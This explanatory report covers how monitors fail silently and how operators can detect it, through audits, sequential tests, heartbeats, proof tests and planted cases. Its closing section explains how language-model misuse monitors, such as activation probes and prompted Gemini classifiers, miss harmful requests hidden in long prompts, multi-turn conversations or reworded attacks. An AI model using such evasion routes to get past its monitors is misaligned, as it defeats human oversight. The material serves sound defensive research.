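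This model is too simple to give everyone a high probability. If the lender saw outcomes for all applicants, the best choice would be θ = 0, which gives everyone a probability of one half. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the lender accepts only the first kind of applicant. They all repay, so retraining pushes θ up to B. With B at 5, the model gives the other 90% of applicants a repayment probability below 1%, and the lender never sees an outcome that would correct it.

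In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, adding data from earlier rounds hardly helped. Valdrighi and colleagues got better results by estimating a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and training the model for the worst case in that range. They based the range on similar applicants whom the lender had accepted before. The resulting model did almost as well as one trained on everyone's outcomes. However, the range also depends on how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants, which the lender cannot learn from accepted applicants alone. In one version of the experiment, the researchers estimated this difference from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

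### When acting on an alarm changes the outcome

Checking what happened after an alarm may also fail to show whether the alarm was correct. If a monitor predicts septic shock and doctors give antibiotics in time, the shock never happens and the alarm looks false. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged patients would have gone into shock without treatment, and treatment prevents it in half of them. The records show 20 cases of shock among 100 alarms, so precision appears to be 20% instead of 40%.

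Researchers call this effect performativity. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) show that trying to avoid it by judging the monitor only on untreated patients, whose outcomes it did not change, can mislead. Untreated patients are mostly those with low predicted risk, and the mix changes as clinicians come to trust the model more or less.

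In a hypothetical example, a perfectly calibrated model gives 500 patients a 10% risk and another 500 a 50% risk. Doctors treat 10% of the first group. At first they treat 80% of the second, but as they come to trust the model, they treat 95%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated patients with 10% risk | 450 | 450 |
| Untreated patients with 50% risk | 100 | 25 |
| Average Brier score of untreated patients | 0.119 | 0.098 |
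| Share of untreated high-risk patients who fall ill | 50% | 50% |

A lower Brier score is better, so the model seems to have improved, although neither the model nor the patients' underlying risks have changed. Growing trust could also mask a real decline in the model's performance. The last row is more reliable because it compares patients with the same predicted risk.

Feng and colleagues therefore monitor calibration, which here means whether the share of untreated patients who fall ill matches the predicted risk at each level. They prove that this works under either of two assumptions:

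- Among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The comparison can also take account of other recorded facts that influence doctors.
- Doctors do use unrecorded information, but the resulting error at each level of risk stays the same over time. The measured risk may then be wrong, but changes in it are still correct.

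The method uses a version of CUSUM to detect a change. For each untreated patient, it takes the outcome (1 or 0), subtracts the probability expected before any change, and weights the difference by factors such as the predicted risk. For each possible starting date, it adds up these values from then to the present, and it raises an alarm if the largest total exceeds a limit. It sets the limit by simulating many sequences of outcomes for the same patients, assuming no change, so the limit adjusts as the mix of untreated patients changes.

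The method still needs untreated patients at the levels of risk where the model has become worse. In a simulation where the change was largest among high-risk patients, the method took longer to detect it when clinicians trusted the model more, because they left fewer of those patients untreated. An alternative method that gave extra weight to the few untreated high-risk patients never detected the change at the highest level of trust.

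Feng and colleagues also tried their method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia, using patients from January 2018 to May 2019. The simulated monitoring, which allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm, began in mid-December 2019 and raised an alarm in late 2020. Possible reasons include a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic, the effects of COVID-19 on patients' health, and changes in how the hospital gave anti-nausea drugs.

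The last of these makes the alarm harder to interpret. The analysis used the first assumption. If doctors had begun choosing patients for the drugs in a way the records did not capture, calibration among untreated patients could have changed without any decline in the model. The model was also already weak. When the researchers kept retraining it and started monitoring in October 2020, they found no loss of calibration, but its AUC rose only from 0.54 to 0.59.

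### What a random audit costs

An operator can estimate recall by checking a random sample of items the monitor did not flag. In the network example, the monitor misses about 2.5 attacks a day among 9,893 unflagged items (0.025%). After the attackers change their method, it misses about 9.1 a day among 9,899 (0.092%). A random sample of 10,000 unflagged items, collected over several weeks, would contain about 2.5 missed attacks before the change and 9.2 after it.

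Suppose the operator treats six or more missed attacks in the sample as a sign of trouble. The count follows a Poisson distribution, so this rule detects the change about 90% of the time and gives a false alarm about 4% of the time. Smaller audits are much less useful.

| Unflagged items checked | Missed attacks expected before and after | Alarm if the audit finds at least | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the change |
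|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 and 0.92 | 2 | 3% | 23% |
| 3,000 | 0.76 and 2.8 | 3 | 4% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 and 9.2 | 6 | 4% | 89% |
| 20,000 | 5.1 and 18 | 10 | 3% | 99% |

Checking 10,000 items is as much work as checking three months of alarms. It would take 833 hours at 12 items an hour, the rate Erbacher assumed for alarms. If the operator spread the sample over the month after the change, the monitor would miss about 270 attacks during that month.

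Even this audit gives only a rough estimate of recall. Before the change, the true recall is 75%, and the audit would usually find between one and five missed attacks. Finding one would give an estimate of 88%, while finding five would give an estimate of 60%.

Unlike a count of alarms, however, the audit can distinguish a loss of recall from a lull in attacks. If confirmed attacks fall from seven or eight a day to about one because there are fewer attacks, missed attacks also fall, to about 0.3 a day. If they fall because the monitor has got worse, missed attacks rise to nine a day. An operator who has already noticed the fall only needs to tell these two explanations apart, and auditing 2,500 items is enough to do that. The audit would find at least one missed attack 90% of the time if recall had dropped, and about 8% of the time in a lull.

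### Sampling near the threshold

Missed attacks are easier to find among items that scored just below the alarm threshold. The network monitor's threshold is 2.33. Before the change, only 8% of unflagged items score between 1.33 and 2.33, but they include 81% of the missed attacks. Checking 1,000 of these items finds as many missed attacks as checking 10,000 unflagged items at random.

This works less well if new attacks score far below the threshold, as the following table shows. The first row describes the old attacks, and the third describes the new method.

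| Average attack score | Attacks missed a day | Expected in 1,000 random unflagged items | Expected in 1,000 items near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.64 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 0.92 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the average attack score falls to 2, 1,000 checks near the threshold detect the change 31% of the time, compared with 13% for 1,000 random checks, with similar false alarm rates. If it falls to 1, random checks do better, detecting the change 23% of the time compared with 13% for checks near the threshold. If it falls to 0, the monitor misses nearly every attack, but reviewers who check only near the threshold find fewer missed attacks than before and may conclude that the monitor has improved.

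The operator could split the checks, with 500 near the threshold and 500 among the remaining unflagged items, so that every item has some chance of being checked. But with the new attacks, the second 500 would include a missed attack only about 29% of the time, so the operator would still need many more checks to notice low-scoring attacks.

### Tracking errors as labels arrive

Operators rarely collect all their labels at once. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* presents a test that operators can update with each new label. It needs a loss with a fixed range, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and has three steps:

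1. From labelled reference data, calculate an upper limit U on the model's old error rate.
2. After each new label, calculate a lower limit L on the average error rate since monitoring began.
3. Raise an alarm if L exceeds U by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

The second limit must hold at every step at once, so it is wider than an ordinary confidence limit. In return, the test caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm, as the martingales in WATCH do. The new data can keep changing in any way, as long as the items are independent. The labelled items must also represent the stream, so labelling only the items that raised alarms would not be enough to track missed attacks.

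Podkopaev and Ramdas gave a network trained on clean handwritten digits several kinds of altered images, and tested whether its error rate had risen by more than 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, though people would probably find that change the easiest to ignore. The test raised no alarm for alterations that looked worse but had little effect on the error rate.

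The test averages over the whole period, so a long good record can delay an alarm. If a model has a 10% error rate on its first 1,000 items and 30% on later ones, the average takes about another 333 items to pass 15%. After 10,000 good items, it would take about 3,333. The operator can start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of them does, but this guarantees only the average time between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method, which detects larger rises in the error rate sooner.

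When attacks are rare, comparing the old and new error rates takes many labels, partly because the old rate is uncertain too. Suppose the network operator has audited 10,000 unflagged items from the reference data and found three missed attacks. The 95% upper limit on the old rate is then about 7.8 per 10,000, not far below the new rate of 9.2 per 10,000. Even a one-off test would need about 120,000 new labels for an even chance of showing that the new rate exceeds this limit. The audit calculation above avoided this problem by assuming the operator knew the old rate exactly.

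### Adding a second model's labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of true labels needed by having a helper model label the rest. The helper makes mistakes, so the method uses a few true labels to correct its estimate:

estimated error rate = η × H_unlabelled + (T − η × H_labelled)

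H is the monitored model's error rate according to the helper's labels, measured separately on items without and with true labels. T is the model's error rate according to the true labels, and η controls how much the estimate relies on the helper.

For example, the helper's labels might give an error rate of 20% on 1,000 unlabelled items and 18% on 100 labelled ones, where the true labels give 15%. With η = 1, the estimate is 20 + 15 − 18 = 17%. The estimate is right on average, however poor the helper is, because the helper's bias affects both the 20% and the 18% and cancels out. This requires that labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution at each step and that η depend only on earlier data. The chance of a false alarm then has the same kind of guarantee as in the test that uses only true labels. Methods that estimate performance with no labels need further assumptions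 for such a guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues tested the new method with one true label and 15 unlabelled items at each step, and allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. On images with increasing noise, the average error passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the test with only true labels at about step 800, while a method without labels never raised one. When a language model began to receive harder questions, its error passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the test with only true labels at about step 530. Better helpers shortened the delay further.

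These gains are modest, and the method can be slower than using true labels alone. Subtracting the helper's errors widens the range of possible estimates, which loosens the limits unless the helper's ratings match the true labels closely enough to offset this. On the network, a helper that rated every unflagged item as harmless would add no information about missed attacks. With one true label a day, one of the new missed attacks would then turn up about once every three years.

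### Late and unreliable labels

The test that uses only true labels still works if labels arrive late in batches, but the alarm comes later too. The problem is worse if an operator treats an item as harmless because nobody has reported it yet. Suppose a bank misses 20 frauds a day and customers report 30% of them within a day, so the bank hears of six. Then a new kind of fraud that is harder to notice raises the number missed to 68 a day. If customers report only 9% of those within a day, the bank still hears of about six. Waiting longer before counting reports helps only if most victims eventually notice the fraud.

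Some outcomes are never observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. It evaluates predictions in the usual way for patients whose outcome is certain, and uses experts' estimates of what would have happened for the others. These estimates cover patients whom the ordinary evaluation leaves out, but they can be wrong, and nobody can check them against what would really have happened.

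Audit reviewers can also make mistakes, especially with a kind of attack they have not seen before. If they recognised only half of the new attacks in the sample of 10,000, they would find between four and five on average, and the chance of reaching the alarm level of six would drop from about 90% to 31%. If they recognised 28%, they would find about 2.5, the same as before the attackers changed their method. Planted test cases avoid this problem because whoever plants them knows the correct answer.

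## Can test cases with known answers show that a monitor still works?

Test cases with known answers can show that a monitor still catches the kinds of items they contain, and they require far fewer items than a random audit. Passing them doesn't show whether the monitor would catch other kinds of attack, so an old test set can give false reassurance after attackers change their methods.

### The alarm software that stopped in August 2003

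On 14 August 2003, the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, received its last valid alarm at about 14:14. The company's analysis suggests the alarm software stalled while processing one event, and new readings piled up behind it until they overflowed. According to the official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, more than an hour passed before anyone in the control room realized the computers were not working properly. Without alarms, the operators continued to believe the grid was in a satisfactory state.

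FirstEnergy's operators had one good clue early on. At 14:27 a high-voltage line between FirstEnergy and a neighbouring company, AEP, switched off and came back on. AEP phoned five minutes later to ask about it, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for the event. The event was in effect a test with a known answer, which the alarm software had failed, but the operator dismissed AEP's information as inaccurate or irrelevant.

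The company's main server failed at 14:41 and the backup 13 minutes later, and each automatically paged the computer engineers. They restarted the main server at 15:08. Its start-up checks confirmed that every expected program was running, so the engineers believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still frozen, but the engineers did not ask the control room whether any were arriving. An operator told them about the missing alarms at 15:42. By then three major lines had failed after touching overgrown trees, and the blackout began to spread about 25 minutes later. It reached eight states and Canada, and the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* describes it as the largest in North American history.

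The stalled software was only part of the cause. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations. One such decision concerned FirstEnergy's alarm system, which had no function to notify operators of its own failure, although alarm systems can have one.

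### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

A watchdog timer counts down until the program it supervises resets it with a regular signal, called a heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops, the watchdog may restart the program, switch to a standby or put the equipment into a safe state. arc42's *Watchdog supervision*, an entry in a reference work on software design, stresses that the watchdog must be independent, so that whatever hangs the program does not also hang the watchdog.

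NERC's *TOP-010-1* now requires American grid operators to have a monitor that notifies staff when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeats and watchdogs as examples, and adds that a stall in the alarm processor must not stop the monitor.

How much a heartbeat confirms depends on which part of the system sends it. After the restart at 15:08, a heartbeat from FirstEnergy's server would have looked normal, because the server and its programs were running. If the alarm software had sent a heartbeat only after it finished processing each event, the heartbeat would have stopped when the first event stalled. The same problem affects network equipment. After grid operators lost their monitoring because a pair of switches had half-failed, PJM, which runs a large part of the eastern American grid, was still listing robust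 heartbeats among the lessons of another incident in 2025. PJM (2023) had more specifically recommended a health check that confirms a firewall can reach devices beyond the nearest switch.

Even a well-placed heartbeat cannot reveal that a monitor is finishing its work but detecting nothing. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a production system for language-model agents in which 67 checks had been executing empty strings for months. An empty command normally finishes without an error, so a heartbeat sent after each check would probably have looked healthy. In the network example, the monitor scores 10,000 items a day before and after the attackers change their method, so its heartbeat stays the same.

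### Proof tests for safety equipment

Engineers who design emergency equipment have a similar problem. A valve that should close when the pressure gets too high may stay open for years, and if it has rusted in place, nobody will know until it has to close. Engineers in functional safety, the field that deals with such equipment, call this a dangerous undetected failure. The remedy is a proof test, in which staff trigger the device on purpose and repair it if it doesn't work.

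The standard IEC 61508 has a simple formula for how much protection this gives. If dangerous failures occur at a rate λ and staff test the device every T years, then

average probability of being out of action ≈ λT / 2

The formula comes from averaging over the time between tests. At time t after a test, the probability that the device has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This approximation rises steadily from 0 just after one test to λT just before the next, so its average is λT/2.

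For a device with one dangerous failure in ten years, the failure rate λ is 0.1 a year. With yearly tests, the average probability that the device has an undetected dangerous failure is 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%. With monthly tests, it is 0.1 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.4%.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, states two conditions. Repairs must take little time compared with the interval between tests, and the device must face a real emergency no more than once a year and no more than twice per test interval. The network monitor faces ten attacks a day, far more than the second condition allows. The arithmetic would still give the share of time the monitor spends broken, provided nobody notices a breakdown between tests.

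The simple formula also assumes that the test finds every failure. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a paper from a maker of industrial control equipment, gives a version for a test that finds only a share C of them:

average probability ≈ CλT / 2 + (1 − C)λL / 2

L is the device's whole working life, because a failure the test cannot find stays hidden until someone replaces the device. The table uses the same device as before, with a working life of ten years.

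| | Yearly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| The test finds every failure | 5% | 0.4% |
| The test finds 90% of failures | 9.5% | 5.4% |

Testing twelve times as often reduces the risk by more than nine-tenths in the first row, but by less than half in the second.

Distribution shift is an extreme case of a failure that the test cannot find. The formula assumes that failures happen to the device itself, at a constant rate, and that a device that passes its test will work when needed. After the attackers change their method, the network monitor is still intact and gives the old test cases the same scores as when its builders tested it, so it still passes. C is therefore zero for this failure, and repeating the test does not help.

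The formula fits software poorly even without a shift. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, which models software as having a constant probability of failure each time it is called on, notes that the measure is mainly meant for hardware. Software doesn't wear out, so its probability of failure depends on how often it meets inputs it gets wrong. The network monitor's probability of failure rises from 25% on the old attacks to 91% on the new ones, although its code is unchanged.

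### Planted threats in airport X-rays

Airports test their security screeners with threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a remark by Broadbent in 1964 about radar operators and industrial inspectors.

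Screeners are people, not automated monitors, but TIP allows a rare comparison between planted tests and a more realistic measure. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw between 2015 and 2019. They also used 1,184 covert tests from the same period, in which the airport sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items in their baggage.

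Screeners who caught more of the planted images, and so had higher TIP scores, also did better in the covert tests. A TIP score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of catching a test item, equivalent to a detection rate of roughly 85% instead of 79%. But the planted images were easier to catch, with the average TIP score rising to about 90% in the later part of the study, compared with 79% of items caught in covert tests. Buser and colleagues conclude that TIP can be used to compare people or periods, but that a screener with a score of 90% should not be expected to catch 90% of real threats. One likely reason is that planted images can look artificial. In an earlier study at an international airport, screeners thought about a third of them looked unrealistic.

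The rise in scores over the four years is also hard to interpret, because the data could not show whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. Each of the airport's two libraries held about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. An automated monitor can also learn to recognise planted items if its builders let them into the training data.

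Easy tests are also worse at telling screeners apart. In the first six months, 93 images per screener were enough for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between people. In the last six months, when most scores were bunched near the top, it took 189 images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images as the average score approaches 90%. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had already recommended a large image library representative of the items screeners need to find.

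TIP is also used because it may improve the performance it measures. People are more likely to miss targets when targets are rare, and planted threats make them more common. Planted cases don't improve a program with a fixed threshold in this way, but they might help the investigators who check its alarms.

### Planting attacks in the network example

Suppose the network operator plants harmless versions of 20 attacks in the live traffic each week. How many the monitor catches depends on which attacks the operator chooses.

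| | Before the attackers change their method | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on real attacks | 75% | 9% |
| Caught out of 20 planted attacks of the old kind | 15 | 15 |
| Caught out of 20 planted attacks of the new kind | 2 | 2 |
| Caught out of 20 planted attacks like the current real ones | 15 | 2 |

The second row shows how test cases can give false reassurance. The old attacks still score as they always did, so the monitor catches about 75% of them every week while it misses nine in ten real attacks. The third row shows an advantage over every method that waits for data to change, because an operator who thought of the new attack method first would find the weakness before any attacker had used it.

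A small test can detect a loss this large. Suppose the operator plants 20 attacks like the current ones and investigates whenever the monitor catches fewer than ten. Chance alone will trigger an investigation about 0.4% of the time, while attacks using the new method will trigger one almost every time. A random audit of unflagged items needed 10,000 checks for a 90% chance of detecting the problem. Smaller losses take more tests. If recall fell from 75% to 60%, the same rule would trigger an investigation only 13% of the time. Planting 100 attacks and investigating when the monitor catches fewer than 65 would raise that to 82%, with a false alarm rate of about 1%.

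The operator also has to count catches separately for each kind of attack. If 15 of the 20 planted attacks are old and five are new, the monitor catches about 12 in total, probably including at most one of the new ones. That total would not look alarming, because a monitor that caught 75% of every kind would catch 12 or fewer about 10% of the time.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) automates this kind of test for security detectors. A generator produces attack scenarios with known answers, and the detectors process them as if they were live. Ten runs establish a normal range for each detector. A new run fails if recall is more than three standard deviations below its average, or if false positives are more than three standard deviations above theirs. In the trial, every result was within range. One detector had a recall of 0.78, against an average of 0.76 and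 a standard deviation of 0.04. The paper proposes running the test nightly and before any change to a rule or model.

The range is fairly wide, since that detector's recall could fall to 0.64 before the test failed. The same generator produces every scenario, so a new run varies the details of the attacks more than it adds new methods.

Such a test is good at finding lost data. When the researchers replayed the scenarios without the logs from running production systems, the same detector's recall fell from 0.78 to 0.28. To reveal such a fault in use, a planted case has to enter at the start of the data's path. In the earlier example, a change of log format made the network monitor record zero failed logins for every item. The monitor would still catch 15 of 20 old attacks if the operator fed ready-made lists of numbers straight into the model, but only about two if the operator made real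 failed logins on a test account, because the count would arrive as zero. The test should also end where the alarm is needed, which at FirstEnergy was the operator's screen.

### Finding test cases for attacks nobody has seen

A red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf, can supply new test cases. The results depend on the testers' effort, and a red team that uses only easy methods will make almost any monitor look good. In the airport's covert tests, which work much the same way, the odds of finding the item were about an eighth as high in the tests that the airport rated most complex as in the simplest.

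Recent incidents make more realistic test cases, but someone has to discover them first. If the operator takes them only from the monitor's alarms, the test set will contain only attacks the monitor already catches. Incidents discovered through complaints or at other organisations are more useful.

Test cases are easy to generate in large numbers, but they may differ from real ones in ways that matter. Practitioners interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) said it was difficult to "truly test ML components" with synthetic data, which cannot reproduce the scale and distribution of production data. The worst generated tests are circular. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) describes a program that writes keyword rules for security software. To test each rule, its developers built a log line from the rule's own first keyword and checked that the rule fired. They acknowledge that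 a perfect score on this test confirms that the software runs, but not that the rules would catch new attacks. Their test for false alarms was more informative, because the harmless lines did not come from the rules. Of 800 checks of a web rule against an ordinary request, four produced a false alarm.

Good test cases also lose their value if builders tune the monitor on them. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) examined the published code of several intrusion detectors and found that developers had also used the labelled test attacks to help choose thresholds or model versions. One detector's code retrained it until its recall on the test attacks exceeded 80% and its precision exceeded 70%. Another, Orthrus, saved a version after each round of training and reported the one that did best on the test. On one dataset, the selected version's detection score averaged 0.37, compared with 0.10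 for the version from the end of training. Both figures are uncertain because each comes from only five runs, but the selected version also scored higher on the other datasets.

No source of test cases covers every attack. Suppose a monitor catches 75% of attacks that use methods in the operator's test set, but only 9% of attacks that use methods nobody thought of. If next year's attacks are split evenly between the two, the operator will measure 75% recall on the test set, while the monitor's true recall will be 42%.

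### Checking the checks

The tests used to check a monitor can also fail silently. Southwest Power Pool coordinates the grid across 14 American states. According to *Summary of NERC Penalties*, by the compliance consultancy Certrec, a program meant to verify the organisation's alarm database began to switch off the alarms for some high-voltage equipment on 1 January 2016. The organisation already had several other ways to confirm that its alarms worked, but none detected the fault. Staff discovered it on 15 May 2017, when they applied a new check to the database. The organisation later agreed to a penalty of $280,000.

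The fault was easy to miss because most alarms still worked. NERC's *Notice of Penalty* reports that the fault affected 1% of the lines and 8% of the transformers that the organisation monitored. A daily test that simulated an overload on one randomly chosen transformer would have taken about 12 days on average to reach an affected one, and the same test on lines would have taken about 100 days. Testing every line and transformer in turn would have found all the affected ones.

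Any check added to a monitor also needs checking, and a practical way to do that is to break something on purpose. *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, which reported the 67 empty checks, keeps a set of faults that its detectors should catch. For each fault, the test switches off the one detector responsible for catching it and runs again. The fault must now go undetected. If the test still reports success, it was never measuring that detector. In the paper's results, the detectors caught all six known faults and raised no alarms on four clean cases, but these are too few cases to estimate recall or a false positive rate.

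The same project keeps a separate collection of faults that its detectors are not expected to catch. It records how many the detectors miss but never blocks a software release over them. According to the paper, someone would be tempted to reclassify the hard cases if a release depended on that number.

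## How do monitors of language models fail when the inputs or the model change?

A monitor of a language model can fail silently when users send prompts that are much longer than its training prompts, or that make similar requests in a different way. If the monitor reads the model's internal states, it can also fail after an update to the model, even if the prompts stay the same. Researchers have repaired many such failures in tests, but a monitor can keep a high AUC after an update and still miss more than twice as many harmful prompts as before at its old threshold.

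### Three kinds of monitor

Companies that offer language models use monitors to flag requests for help with cyberattacks and other harmful activities. Three kinds are common:

- A text classifier is a model that somebody has trained to sort text into harmful and harmless. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model fine-tuned to classify prompts.
- A prompted language model is a general-purpose model with written instructions to judge whether a text is harmful.
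- An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal states. The model computes a long list of numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

Monitoring a language model with a second, equally capable one could double the compute needed for every request. A probe adds very little because it reads internal states that the monitored model computes anyway. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Linear Probes* that most requests are harmless, so a dedicated language model is an inefficient way to check all of them.

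Changes in what users send can affect probes, text classifiers and prompted monitors. A change in the monitored model mainly affects probes. A text classifier gives a prompt the same score whichever model it protects, but if it also checks replies, it will receive different ones after that model is updated. A prompted monitor can change when somebody updates the model it runs on.

### From short prompts to long ones

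*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed monitors to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. The task is difficult because people who defend networks ask similar questions.

The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and conversations, chose the thresholds using other short prompts, and tested on data that differed from both. The long test prompts were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The researchers made them by placing a short request before, after or in the middle of a large amount of code.

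| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | False positive rate, short ordinary prompts | False positive rate, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 14% | 99% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with rolling window | 9% | 3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
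| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11% | 55% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 9% | 6% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16% | 13% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The averaging probe caught 86% of attacks in short prompts but less than 1% in long ones, where its false positive rate was half as high. If users gradually moved to longer prompts, an operator would see somewhat fewer alarms, nearly all of them false as before, and might well take the drop as an improvement.

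Flash Lite, the smallest of the three prompted models, failed in the same way. The share of attacks it missed rose from 11% in short prompts to 55% in long ones, and its false positive rate fell. Flash and Pro missed slightly fewer attacks in long prompts. So a prompted monitor can also fail silently on long inputs, and an operator who switches to a cheaper model of the same family can't assume it will detect attacks in them as well. The researchers tried eight other sets of instructions for the prompted models and found no significant improvement.

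### Why averaging hides a harmful passage

The averaging probe gives each token a score and takes the mean. Suppose a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores 5 per token, harmless tokens score −1 each, and the probe raises an alarm if the mean is above 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the mean is (100 × 5 − 100) / 200 = 2, so the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the mean is (100 × 5 − 899,900) / 900,000, or about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 that a harmless prompt would score. With these numbers, the probe misses the passage in any prompt longer than 600 tokens.

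An attention probe uses a weighted average and learns how much weight to give each token. If each harmful token has about 148 (e⁵) times the weight of a harmless one, the same passage can still raise an alarm in a prompt of 70,000 tokens. But at 900,000 tokens, the passage has only 1.6% of the total weight and the score is −0.90.

Kramár and colleagues tried replacing the average with a maximum. One of their designs, MultiMax, keeps only the highest token score from each of several scoring rules. Another, the rolling-window probe in the table, calculates a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. In the example, at least one run lies entirely inside the harmful passage, so this probe gives a score of 5 however long the prompt is.

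| Length of prompt | Simple average | Attention-weighted average | Highest ten-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 10,000 tokens | −0.9 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 900,000 tokens | −1.0 | −0.9 | 5 |

Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, which have more places where a harmless passage can score high by chance. If each window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance. In practice, one version of MultiMax caught every attack in the long prompts but also raised an alarm on 44% of ordinary long prompts. The rolling-window probe had a false positive rate of 1.2%.

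The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it closed roughly half of the gap in test error between the ordinary attention probe and the best probe the researchers thought possible. The designs it found also relied on maxima.

Training on long prompts also worked, but it was 22 times as expensive. The internal states for a million tokens take up so much memory that the researchers had to keep moving data in and out of the processors. A better design gave similar results without the extra cost, at least for this change in prompt length.

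### Conversations and reworded attacks

The new designs helped less with other changes in the inputs. The test data included conversations that began innocently and became harmful over several turns, attacks altered with publicly known methods of getting past safeguards, and attacks that another language model had rewritten as stories.

| Monitor | Conversations missed | Known alterations missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
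|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 63% | 70% | 48% |
| Attention probe with rolling window | 26% | 2% | 42% |
| Best AlphaEvolve probe | 32% | 11% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 14% | 9% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 21% | 11% | 34% |

Including similar conversations in the training data did not produce a reliable monitor. No method was best on every test. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

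The study compared methods by combining each one's results into a single error figure. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. The averaging probe's error was only 6.2%, even though it missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. The best new probes had errors of about 2.5%, compared with 2.0% for Flash and 2.2% for Pro. The paper claims in one passage that a probe did better than all the prompted models, but its results do not support this.

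The study covered one kind of misuse and examined only users' inputs, not the model's replies. Many of its comparisons had wide margins of error. Google still used the findings when it added misuse probes to public versions of Gemini.

Probes can also get worse when the new data seem closely related to the old. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved probes between two collections of maths problems without changing the model. Standard probes had an AUC of 0.63 on the new collection, while probes that described each internal state by its similarity to a set of reference examples reached 0.75. For detecting harmful content, both kinds of probe had average AUCs of about 0.78.

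### Sending uncertain prompts to a larger model

A cascade uses a monitor that needs little compute for most items and one that needs more for the rest. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a prompted model, using two thresholds. The system classifies a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if the score is above the upper one. It runs the prompted model only on prompts with scores in between.

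When the probe sent 8% of prompts to Flash, the combined system had a lower error than either monitor alone. Another setting cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash and still had a lower error. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually increased the error, because Flash misclassified some prompts that the probe had classified correctly. These comparisons are uncertain because the margins of error for most settings overlap.

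A cascade can correct the probe's errors only on prompts that score between its two thresholds, because only those go to the larger model. In the earlier example, the averaging probe gives the long harmful prompt a score of −0.999, almost the same as a harmless one. That is well below any sensible lower threshold, so the cascade would not send the prompt to the larger model. A cascade with this probe could therefore miss nearly all attacks in long prompts, even if the larger model made no errors. The cascade could also send on prompts that an out-of-distribution detector flags, subject to the limits described earlier.

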